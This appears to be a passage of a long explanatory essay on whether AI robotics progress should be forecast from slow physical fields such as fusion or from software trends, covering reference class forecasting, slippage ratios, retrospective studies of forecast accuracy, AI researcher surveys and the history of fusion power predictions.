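# Should progress in AI robotics be forecast from the record of fusion, synthetic cells and humanoid robots, or from software trends?

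## What does it mean to forecast robots from the record of other technologies?

AI robotics is the branch of engineering that uses learned software to control machines that move, grasp and carry. The most discussed of these machines is the humanoid robot, which is shaped roughly like a person and which developers hope will take over work in factories, warehouses and homes. Developers, investors and governments want to know when such robots will work well enough to buy. To forecast this, they have to name a milestone, meaning an achievement that people can later judge reached or not, and give it a date or a probability.

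Forecasters can compare robots with two very different groups of technologies. Robots are physical machines, like fusion reactors, and for decades people have predicted when fusion power would arrive and mostly been wrong. Robots run by AI also belong with computing and language models, whose abilities have improved quickly and fairly steadily. Much of the disagreement about robots depends on which of these records a forecaster starts from.

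### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school course on decision making for Israel's education ministry. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he recalls that after about a year of weekly meetings he asked everyone to write down how long the textbook would still take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that around 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had all taken between seven and ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average, although his own estimate had been about two years. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

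The guess of two years was an inside view, a forecast from the details of the case, here the outline, the number of chapters and the pace so far. Fox's second answer was an outside view, a forecast from what happened in similar cases. Those cases form a reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how late, its members reached their milestone. Kahneman claims only that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the forecaster should start there and adjust for what is special about the case. He does not treat the story as proof, and calls the close match between Fox's figures and the actual eight years a fluke.

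*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a research report for the US Defense Department, first presented the idea and explained why plans run late. A building is finished on schedule only if no delivery fails, no strike happens and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but many are possible. With ten independent hazards of 10 percent each, the chance of escaping all ten is only about 35 percent. Planners who know this add some slack, but usually too little, because they stay close to their first estimate. Kahneman and Tversky called this habit the planning fallacy and noted that it persists even when planners are penalized for underestimating.

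They still wanted forecasters to use expert judgment. In their example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. If the expert can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time, the forecaster should move about 60 percent of the way from the average to the expert's estimate (twice 0.8, minus 1), which gives 8,800. If the expert picks no better than chance, the forecast should be the average. The weight an insider's view deserves therefore depends on how well insiders have predicted such things before.

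Kahneman and Tversky also saw the difficulty that matters most for robots, which is that some questions have hardly any past cases. Their example was the date of an effective cure for leukemia. As a partial remedy, they suggested comparing a different quantity. Development costs in two unrelated technologies are hard to compare, but the percentages by which those costs exceed their budgets are easier, because plans are unrealistic for much the same reasons everywhere. Without some such argument, there would be little reason to put fusion and robots in the same forecast. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo described a strong tendency among decision makers to treat every case as unique instead.

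### Reference class forecasting

The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a working procedure for public budgets. As Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets it out, reference class forecasting has three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Work out the distribution of outcomes in that class.
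3. Place the new project in that distribution.

The UK Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. For roads, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used 172 completed projects. Half had overrun their budgets by no more than about 15 percent, and 80 percent by no more than 32 percent. A planner with a £100 million road estimate who wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget should therefore ask for £132 million. For rail, the same chance requires an extra 57 percent. Consultants applied that figure to a planned tram line in Edinburgh and raised the base cost from £255 million to £400 million, compared with roughly £320 million in the promoter's business case.

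Flyvbjerg argues that honest error cannot explain such overruns, since honest errors would include overestimates as well as underestimates and would shrink as methods improved. Cost forecasts for transport had been too low for 70 years without getting better. He blames optimism, which is self-deception, and what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately skew their numbers to win funds. A robot company raising money is in much the same position as a city competing for a rail grant, so a forecaster has reason to suspect both.

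*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviewed 61 articles and found the evidence for the method mostly favorable. However, one comparison found that the method beat its rivals only when the new project closely resembled the class, and a long study of a Danish megaproject found no gain in accuracy. Some critics attribute overruns more to complexity and uncertainty than to bias. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the cost of things engineers already know how to build. Nobody has yet built a fusion power plant, so cost estimators have to compare it with other projects of similar novelty. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies.

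Forecasting robots from the record of other technologies raises what philosophers call the reference class problem: the probability of an event can change with the way one classifies it. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that this affects every main interpretation of probability. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates it with a rodeo where about 1 percent of the 1,000 spectators paid, but 9 of the 10 Boy Scouts did, and 2 of the 3 Canadians. The chance that Alfred, the only Canadian Boy Scout, paid is about 1 percent if one counts him as a spectator, 90 percent as a Scout and 67 percent as a Canadian, and no further data exist to choose between them. Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when a model makes many predictions, because each disagreement between two models exposes an error in at least one of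 them. The problem remains for a single prediction about an event that happens only once, such as the arrival of useful humanoid robots.

### What a technology forecast can be about

Even with a good reference class, two people can talk past each other because they have different milestones in mind. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) blamed many bad predictions on people who jump between stages of a technology's life. His four scales are research, hype, use at scale and the reshaping of an economy.

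Research takes ten to twenty years to go from a new idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Brooks counts about sixty years from early computational models of neurons to today's language models. Once the laboratory technique is solid, a rush of work often follows, with notable improvements every six months or so. Hype spreads even faster. Advertisements for AI agents went from absent to everywhere on San Francisco's buses in about a year. Software typically takes 20 years or more to get from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, and hardware takes longer because factories, supply chains and customer support have to grow along with it. Technologies such as shipping containers and home electricity took more than 50 years of continuous use at scale to reshape an economy.

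Hype is a measure of attention, so it can't be reached as a milestone. A forecaster needs to replace it with the finished product, which Brooks treats only as the starting point for use at scale. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives products their own stage in his slides on AI as a "normal technology", and he pairs each stage with its own kind of measurement, from benchmarks for methods to economic indicators for the last stage. Together, the two schemes give four things to forecast.

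| Subject of the forecast | What would settle it for a robot | Brooks's time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | It does the task at least once under chosen conditions | 10 to 20 years from a new idea |
| Finished product | A customer can buy one that does the task reliably | No figure |
| Use at scale | Many customers pay for it and use it routinely | After the product: 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
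| Effect on the economy | Output, jobs or wages change measurably | More than 50 years of use at scale |

Suppose an engineer says that robots will fold laundry by 2028 and a hotel manager says that they will not. Both may be right if the engineer means a demonstration and the manager means deployment, which is repeated, paid and useful work outside the developer's own tests. The boom in robotics adds to the confusion, because onlookers see progress in the laboratory every six months and assume that the later stages will move as fast. Brooks gives an example from his own work in *Deployment at scale takes decades*. A contribution he made 40 years earlier, to a field now central to drones and mobile robots, took 30 years to start becoming practical.

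Brooks's time scales are rules of thumb. He supports them with examples he picked and doesn't count the technologies that spread faster. When a reader asked whether the cycles are getting shorter, he replied that people always believe this time is different. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show whether the cycles are getting shorter. Generative AI is an awkward case for him. According to figures in Narayanan's slides, around 40 percent of US adults were using it within a few years of its arrival, far sooner than 20 years, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Whether that is fast adoption depends on whether a forecaster counts people or hours, and the forecaster has to choose before making the forecast.

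### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether it came true. "Useful humanoid robots by 2030" has none, so its author can always claim success. A better version might require that, by the end of 2030, a company other than the developer has paid for 100 humanoid robots and that each has worked 1,000 hours in a year without a person steering it. The forecast also needs a horizon, the time between making it and the date it names.

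Once the forecast date has passed, the slippage ratio measures how far off the forecast was. It is the actual time to the milestone divided by the forecast time, both counted from the day of the forecast. A ratio of 1 means on time, and a ratio below 1 means early. The ratio follows Kahneman and Tversky, who compare percentages when absolute numbers are not comparable. For ordinary construction, Cantarelli and colleagues list average time overruns of 23 percent for transport projects, 45 percent for dams and 74 percent for hydroelectric power, or ratios of 1.23, 1.45 and 1.74.

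In an invented example, a laboratory forecasts in 2001 that a new battery and a new engine will each arrive within ten years. The battery arrives in 2019, and the engine still hasn't arrived in 2026.

| | Battery | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 10 years | 10 years |
| Time taken | 18 years | 25 years so far |
| Slippage ratio | 1.8 | At least 2.5 |

The engine's ratio of 2.5 is only a minimum. If the engine arrives in 2041, the ratio will be 4, and if it never arrives, there will be no final ratio. An analyst who drops the engine would report that the laboratory's forecasts slip by a factor of 1.8. With the engine included, the average is at least 2.15, and only one of the two milestones has been reached in 25 years. Dropping unfinished cases makes forecasters look more accurate than they are, because the worst forecasts are the most likely to be unfinished. A laboratory that had promised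 only the engine would have no misses on its record.

All of Fox's curriculum teams that finished did so within ten years, but only about 60 percent of the teams finished. A forecast based only on the finishers would make success by year ten look nearly certain. Flyvbjerg built his road class from completed projects, which does little harm if governments finish nearly every road they start. In a field where many attempts fail, counting only completed projects would hide the failures, which are the most important part of the record.

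Analysts should leave out forecasts whose dates have not yet passed. A forecast made in 2022 for 2032, for example, has a minimum ratio of 0.4 in 2026, which is not evidence that the forecast was right or wrong. A ratio also reflects the kind of forecaster it came from. A ratio based on company founders' promises can correct another founder's promise, but applying it to a cautious forecast that already allows for delay would count the delay twice.

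### Two approaches, two dates

One way to forecast progress in robotics is to use the base rate from hard physical fields such as fusion and synthetic cells, where progress has been slow. Another is to assume that robots' capabilities will grow exponentially, as those of computers and language models have.

Suppose a warehouse robot works for 15 minutes between failures in 2026, and that span doubles every year. An eight-hour shift is 32 times as long, so the robot would reach it after five doublings, in 2031. If its developer also promises 2031, a forecaster using a base rate from slow domains would multiply those five years by a slippage ratio. A ratio of 1.8 moves the date to 2035, and a ratio of 2.5 moves it to the late 2030s at the earliest, with some chance that the robot never reaches the milestone. Turning these figures into a probability takes more arithmetic. The trend forecast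 also depends on the assumed doubling time. If the span doubles every two years, the date moves to 2036 even without a slippage ratio.

Those who trust the curve can argue that it measures the robot itself, while a base rate from fusion measures something else. They can add, as Flyvbjerg accepts, that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent. Kahneman and Tversky's answer was that a forecaster who tries to predict exceptional outcomes will catch a few of them only by wrongly calling many ordinary cases exceptional. Extrapolating a trend can also mislead. When Kahneman looked back at his textbook, he saw that the team had projected its pace from the first chapters, which were easier than the rest. Robots may likewise master the easy tasks first, and the last few doublings may be much harder than the early ones.

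The approaches also tend to measure different milestones. Curves usually track what a system can do in tests, whereas a missed date for a fusion plant includes the years needed to build and pay for it. Some of the gap between 2031 and the late 2030s may therefore reflect the difference between demonstration and deployment, and that part would close if both forecasters used the same resolution criteria. The rest is Alfred's problem, because a robot belongs to two classes, machines with motors and hands and AI systems. Which class deserves more weight depends on why the physical projects slipped and whether robots share those causes.

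## Are forecasts about physical technology less accurate than forecasts about computing?

Several researchers who checked old technology forecasts against what happened found that forecasts about computing usually came true more often than forecasts about machines, materials or medicine. The gap is wide in some studies and narrow in others, partly because the researchers scored the forecasts differently.

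### Scores by field

In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters were thinking. About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as a pass.

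Albright then sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including materials, defense, aerospace and health. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. The experts gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of the spread of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to forecasts of months-long human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright thinks forecasters did better on computing because it was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so they could extend a visible trend.

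Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reads this as a claim that 90 to 95 percent would come true, though the wording is ambiguous. On that reading, they were a little overconfident about computing and far too confident about everything else. Their success with computing looks more unusual than their weak results elsewhere. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those decades had come true or were on their way to doing so.

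Military forecasts were more accurate overall but show a gap in the same direction. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) took 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from works written in the 1990s and around 2000, including think-tank studies and a war novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged them. A prediction scored 1 if anyone in the world had qualified a working system in tests, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally. The judges could also give partial credit.

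Predictions averaged 0.76 overall. Those about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons that fire at visible targets, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored lowest, at 0.50. If both groups were equally predictable, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4 times in 1,000, or 35 times in 1,000 under a stricter pass mark. Even so, the physical predictions did much better than those of 1967. One likely reason is that the judges asked only whether a working system existed, not whether an army had bought it.

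Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues report much lower scores in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They checked about 300 forecasts for the US Defense Department and required the timing to be right as well. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39 percent of the forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14 percent at longer ones.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about "autonomous or robotic technologies" were more accurate than the rest. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a follow-up with 1,055 checked forecasts that found the same. On this evidence, robots belong with computing. But Fye and colleagues could not explain the advantage, and of the nine forecast attributes they tested, only method and time horizon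 had a statistically significant effect. Technology area did not.

The forecasting method may matter more than the field. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Technology forecasts succeeded 37 percent of the time and energy forecasts 31 percent, but the set had only 32 energy forecasts, and two more successes would have closed the gap. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48 percent of the time, against 16 percent for expert opinion, though this comparison is rough because all 61 expert forecasts came from a single document. A 1970s NASA report extrapolated trends in space technology, a physical field, and 19 of its 28 forecasts were right.

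If trends are what made computing predictable, as Albright suggests, progress in robotics isn't automatically harder to forecast because robots have motors and hands. That would depend on whether the ability in question has a steady record to extrapolate from.

### What counts as wrong

Albright's experts and the Army scientists both judged forecasts by whether the predicted thing existed by the target year, so an early arrival counted as a success. Fye's team and Mullins allowed an error of 30 percent of the forecast horizon in either direction. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, but fail if it happened in 1994.

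The rule matters most in fields that move faster than people expect. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) reviewed the Hudson Institute's forecasts and concluded that projecting the pace of the 1960s forward would have greatly overestimated change in materials, transport and medicine, and underestimated it only in electronics. A forecaster who underestimates electronics does well when the question is whether something exists by 2000, so part of the 80 percent for computing may come from forecasts that were too cautious. When Mullins applied the 30 percent rule to the 32 Kahn and Wiener forecasts that could be checked, 12 passed.

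Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. These results seem to contradict the idea that technology forecasts are generally too optimistic, but they leave out forecasts of events that never happened, such as human hibernation. They therefore probably understate error more in fields with more such failures.

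A forecast with a short deadline can also be marked wrong even though the predicted event happens later. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, grades its own 12-month forecasts on its *Predictions* page, which counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. One miss was a 2023 forecast that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. The report marked it wrong a year later, and it came true after that. The report considers its worst recent miss to be a forecast that investment in humanoid robots would trail off.

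Most of the studies also dropped vague forecasts. Kott and Perconti excluded loose statements, such as one about the "growing role of information", and removed caveats from those they kept, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". Excluding vague forecasts makes forecasters look better if those forecasts were weak, but removing caveats makes them look worse by turning cautious statements into firm ones. Mullins's team discarded only 8 of 769 forecasts as unusable but could not verify another 325. Proving that something never happened is often harder than finding the date when it did, so the unverified forecasts may include many failures. None of these studies counted technologies that arrived without being forecast.

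The choice of judge can matter more than any of this. The futurist Andy Hines writes on the blog Hinesight that he judged the 100 forecasts from 1967 himself and got results close to the panel's. But the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts by extending exponential trends, rated 86 percent of his own predictions entirely or essentially correct, while the programmer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent. The Army scientists were judging predictions in their own line of work, and the paper's authors held senior posts at a laboratory that has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are useful. That might explain a generous average, but it gives the judges no obvious reason to favor forecasts about sensors over forecasts about guns.

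### What AI researchers expected in 2016

These studies' forecasts came from different people using different methods, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the field. It is better to ask the same people about both kinds of task. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked in May and June 2016 when each of 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. At least 24 people answered for each task.

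Only three of the tasks needed a robot body. They appear below with some of the software tasks. The median date is when the combined forecast reached 50 percent.

| Task | Median date | Outcome as of late 2026 | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at the game Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | Not reached by January 2022 | At least 1.8 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | Reached in July 2019 | 0.9 |
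| **Fold laundry as well and as fast as a store employee** | Early 2022 | Apparently still open | At least 1.9 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time | Mid-2022 | Unsettled: Grandmaster level in 2019 | None |
| **Assemble any Lego set from its instructions** | Late 2024 | Apparently still open | At least 1.25 |
| Outplay professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | Reached in March 2020 | 0.4 |
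| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | Early 2026 | Reached by 2023 | 0.7 |
| **Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km on two legs** | Early 2028 | Apparently feasible in 2026 | 0.8 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Reached by 2026 | 0.3 or less |

Seven of these dates have passed, five for software tasks and two for robot tasks. Three of the software tasks were achieved early, Angry Birds was achieved late or not at all, and the result for StarCraft depends on how strictly one reads the question. Both robot tasks are late. Robots fold clothes in demonstrations, but no developer appears to have published a test in which a robot matches a store employee's speed and quality.

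As of 2026, tasks with later forecast dates can only be early successes or unfinished, so they make forecasters look too cautious. Still, the error in mathematics is remarkably large, since the median forecast for the Putnam contest was more than 20 years too late.

The 5 km race is evidence against the idea that physical tasks always arrive later than forecast. In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half marathon in Beijing faster than the human record, so the 5 km race can be called feasible without staging that exact race. Laundry and Lego require skilled handling of varied objects, while running does not. Three tasks are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that "physical" may be too broad a category for forecasting robotics.

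The slippage ratio may also be too high because the forecasts were about when tasks would become feasible, which can be years before anyone bothers to do them. This is a fair defense of the Angry Birds forecast, since few laboratories have a commercial reason to master the game. It is a weaker defense of the laundry forecast, because a machine that folded clothes at human speed would be easy to sell.

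Three years later, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) put 18 of the same tasks to a new group of researchers, in a survey with 296 usable responses. It asked when each task would be achieved and made public, a stricter test than when it would be feasible. Even so, the new dates were earlier for 13 of the 18 tasks, and 29 years earlier for the Putnam contest. The researchers were responding to real progress in software, but their greater optimism about the Lego robot task has not so far made that forecast more accurate.

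Zhang and colleagues also did a first scoring of the 2016 survey. Its respondents had expected about 3.9 of the tasks to be done by January 2022, and two were, poker and Atari. With so few tasks, that difference could easily be chance. Median dates can also be unreliable. When the team combined the 2016 answers in a different way, the date for Atari moved from early 2025 to late 2033. In 2019 the new respondents, who were close to the field, put it at 2024. DeepMind published the result about six months later, so they were off by about four years.

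A much larger round followed in autumn 2023, when *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Only its shortest-term forecasts can be scored so far.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that put AI and energy questions to the same 169 people. Some were domain experts and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

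Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group had put on what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

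Superforecasters and domain experts both overestimated progress in energy technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and the domain experts 60 times as much.

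The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and energy. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about energy, and the two groups scored almost the same across all resolved questions. A forecaster can't correct the errors in both areas by becoming more optimistic or more skeptical about technology in general. Someone who raised every estimate because of the AI results would have done worse on hydrogen.

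The tournament's two sets of questions also measured different stages of development. A benchmark score or an olympiad medal shows what a system can do under test conditions, while the price of hydrogen and the tonnage of captured carbon also depend on factories, customers and subsidies. Energy might have looked less disappointing if the organizers had asked only whether a new device would work. Kott and Perconti's judges asked that kind of question about every technology and still found a gap, but the predictions about physical technology came true about two-thirds of the time. The tournament's starker gap therefore probably reflects the stage measured as well as the field.

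Individual forecasters in the tournament were also less accurate than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities. The trend algorithm also extended each quantity's own past, which people often fail to do, so it didn't assume that hydrogen and language models would progress at the same speed. For a warehouse robot, the equivalent would be to extend a measured series of its own, such as the time it works between failures.

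## What was predicted for fusion power, and what happened?

Fusion power would come from joining light atomic nuclei, the process that heats the sun. The easiest reaction to use joins two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. According to the physicist Richard Post's *Fusion* (1971), a reactor must heat a small amount of fuel to about 100 million degrees, keep it hot until it has released more energy than the heating took, and turn that energy into electricity. Because no solid wall can hold fuel that hot, researchers either trap it in magnetic fields, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak, or crush a tiny pellet of it with lasers so that it burns before it flies apart.

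Fusion offers one of the longest records from which to take a slow-domain base rate.

### Fuel gain, net electricity and a working power plant

The three main milestones for fusion are fuel gain, net electricity and commercial power. Fuel gain, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that heated the fuel. A Q above 1 means the fuel released more energy than it received, but Q leaves out most of the electricity used by the lasers, magnets and pumps. Net electricity accounts for everything the facility uses. A commercial plant has to produce net electricity reliably for years, at a price customers will pay.

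*Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (Belfer Center, 2024, updated January 2026), by the physicist John Holdren, examines the best run of the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, in late 2023. JET produced 11.6 megawatts of fusion power over six seconds from 35 megawatts of heating, so Q was about 0.33. But it needed about 500 megawatts of electricity, and its fusion power would have generated only about 7 megawatts. JET was therefore short of fuel gain by a factor of 3 and short of net electricity by a factor of about 70.

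The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, passed a Q of 1 in December 2022. Its best shot as of Holdren's January 2026 update released 8.6 megajoules. He estimates that this would make about 5 megajoules of electricity, an eightieth of what the shot consumed. NIF fires at most about two shots a day. A power plant would need about ten a second, more than 400,000 times as many, and its fuel pellets would have to cost a few cents each instead of roughly $10,000.

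US officials have fairly good criteria for judging whether a forecast of net electricity from fusion has come true. *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (Hsu, Wurzel and Subramanian, 2026) gives the National Academies' description of a fusion pilot plant, which would have a net output of, for example, more than 50 megawatts for more than three hours without a break, with a route to a full year at full power. A plant that met this description would still leave fusion a long way from supplying much of the country's energy. Congress's audit office, GAO (1979), expected at least two decades between the start of commercialization, which included building demonstration reactors, and a significant contribution to the country's energy.

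No experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumes, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026). Only the first of the three milestones has been reached, and only with lasers.

### The forecasts

In February 1968 *Science News* reported the views of David Rose, an American fusion researcher, under the headline "Power within 30 years". Rose thought that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid, a total of 25 to 35 years. Half a century later, when optimists expected the first plants no sooner than 2040, Temming revisited the forecast in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*.

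Post was also optimistic. In 1971 he thought the next round of experiments would probably be the last before a demonstration that magnetic confinement works under reactor conditions. He gave no year, so nobody can score his prediction, and he admitted that optimism had led his field into "premature rejoicing" before.

In its *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976), the Energy Research and Development Administration, the US agency then in charge of fusion research, aimed for a demonstration reactor in 1998. Congress wrote the plan into law in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, with the goal of putting fusion electricity on the grid by 2000, according to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990) then gave the Secretary of Energy a plan for at least one demonstration power plant by 2025. Between 1976 and 1990, the planned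 wait for a demonstration plant grew from 22 years to 35.

ITER is an international tokamak under construction in France. Its partners intend it to be the first magnetic fusion machine to release more energy than its fuel takes in. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to switch it on in 2016. By 2018 the expected date had moved to 2025. In 2024 ITER's managers moved the start of research to 2034 and the first runs with deuterium and tritium to 2039.

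The most careful forecast of the group came from an outsider, the computer designer Danny Hillis. In 2010 he bet that by the end of 2020 an experiment would produce a controlled fusion reaction yielding "more harnessable energy than was used to ignite it", and he thought lasers were the most likely way for him to win. Long Now, the foundation he helped to start, hosts the bet and notes that NIF's result came two years too late. Also in 2010, NIF's director, Ed Moses, gave a talk at the foundation's invitation and promised "clean fusion power this decade".

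In the table, slippage ratios marked "at least" run up to 2026.

| Year | Forecaster | Milestone | Date given | Outcome by late 2026 | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | David Rose | Fusion power on the grid | 1993 to 2003 | Not reached | At least 1.7 to 2.3 |
| 1976 | ERDA | Demonstration reactor | 1998 | Not reached | At least 2.3 |
| 1980 | US Congress | Demonstration plant on the grid | 2000 | Not reached | At least 2.3 |
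| 1990 | Fusion Policy Advisory Committee | Demonstration power plant | 2025 | Not reached | At least 1.0 |
| 2006 | ITER's partners | ITER switched on | 2016 | Not reached | At least 2.0 |
| 2010 | Ed Moses | Clean fusion power | 2020 | Not reached | At least 1.6 |
| 2010 | Danny Hillis | Fuel gain above 1 | End of 2020 | Reached in December 2022 | 1.2 |
| 2018 | ITER's managers | ITER switched on | 2025 | Not reached, now due in 2034 | At least 1.1 |

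One of the eight milestones has been reached, and it was the only one that required neither a power plant nor a giant new machine. Whether it counts depends on the wording of the bet. NIF reached it in 2022 if "used to ignite it" refers to the energy in the laser light, but nobody has yet done so if it refers to the electricity the lasers drew.

The table is a poor statistical sample. Congress copied its forecast from ERDA, ITER appears twice, and writers who look back at old fusion forecasts tend to pick the ones that failed. The ratios of 1.0 and 1.1 are low mainly because those dates passed only last year. If ITER starts in 2034, the 2018 forecast will have a ratio of 2.3. But I expect a fuller list to change the exact ratios more than the overall picture, because every forecast of fusion electricity by a year that has now passed was wrong.

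### Were the dates only promises about money?

Fusion researchers can fairly defend part of this record by pointing out that the predicted dates assumed enough funding. ERDA estimated that the work from 1978 to the first demonstration reactor would cost about $15 billion in 1978 money, or roughly $75 billion today. Its planners drew up several budget tracks, which they called logics, and the reactor's date ranged from 1993 to 2005 depending on early funding and progress. The 1998 date came from the reference track, Logic III.

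President Carter signed the 1980 act in October, and the following January President Reagan declared the energy crisis over. Officials never carried out the act's provisions, and fusion lost much of its funding. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) said that changed energy and economic circumstances had forced it to change its priorities. Congress cut fusion by 40 percent in the 1996 budget and told the program to concentrate more on plasma science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*.

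ERDA's forecast did not fail in the way Moses's did. Its date of 1998 depended on funding that never came, so the forecast was never tested. It also didn't answer the question most people were asking, which was when fusion plants would arrive. To answer that, an electricity company in 1976 also needed to forecast whether Congress would keep funding fusion. If the chance of Congress staying on track had been 95 percent in any one year, the chance of it doing so in all 22 years to 1998 would have been only about 32 percent. Budget cuts are like the strikes and late deliveries in Kahneman and Tversky's example of the building.

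It is harder to say whether the money would have been enough. Herman (1990) writes in *Fusion*, a history of the field, that although support rose and fell, the scientists never blamed the lack of a reactor on insufficient government funding. Holdren also lists unsolved technical problems. Neutrons from the reaction weaken most structural materials and make many metals intensely radioactive, and a reactor would have to breed its own tritium, which hardly exists in nature. If the money had come, engineers would have faced these problems in the 1990s. They might have solved them or lost another decade.

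ITER is the closest thing to a test of whether funding alone would have kept fusion on time. Governments did pay for it, and it is running about 18 years behind its first schedule, which counts against the idea. But ITER is only one machine, and projects run by a consortium of governments may be slow in general.

Funding probably explains a good deal of the delay between 1980 and 2000 and much less of the delay since. The ratio of 2.3 from the 1976 plan partly reflects Congress's loss of interest, so forecasters should reduce it before applying it to robotics, which is currently well funded. They shouldn't disregard it entirely, because investors can lose interest too.

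### The curve that stopped

Fusion also had a steep curve of its own. The usual measure is the triple product, which is the density of the fuel (n) times its temperature (T) times the confinement time (τ), roughly how long the fuel holds its heat. The reason for multiplying them is simple. At the temperatures a reactor would use, fusion power rises roughly with n²T². The heat in the fuel is proportional to nT, and it leaks away over the time τ, so the losses are proportional to nT/τ. Dividing one by the other gives

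n²T² ÷ (nT/τ) = nTτ

A higher triple product therefore means that fusion covers more of the losses, and above a certain value the fuel keeps itself hot.

Post's article reports that by 1971 the best Soviet tokamak had reached about 10 million degrees at close to reactor density and held its heat for about 10 milliseconds. A reactor needed to reach 100 million degrees and hold its heat for 0.1 to 1 second. The triple product of density, temperature and confinement time was therefore 100 to 1,000 times too low, or seven to ten doublings short. Post knew that one way to close the gap was to build a larger machine, because confinement time grows with the square of a machine's size. A tokamak twice as wide holds its heat about four times as long.

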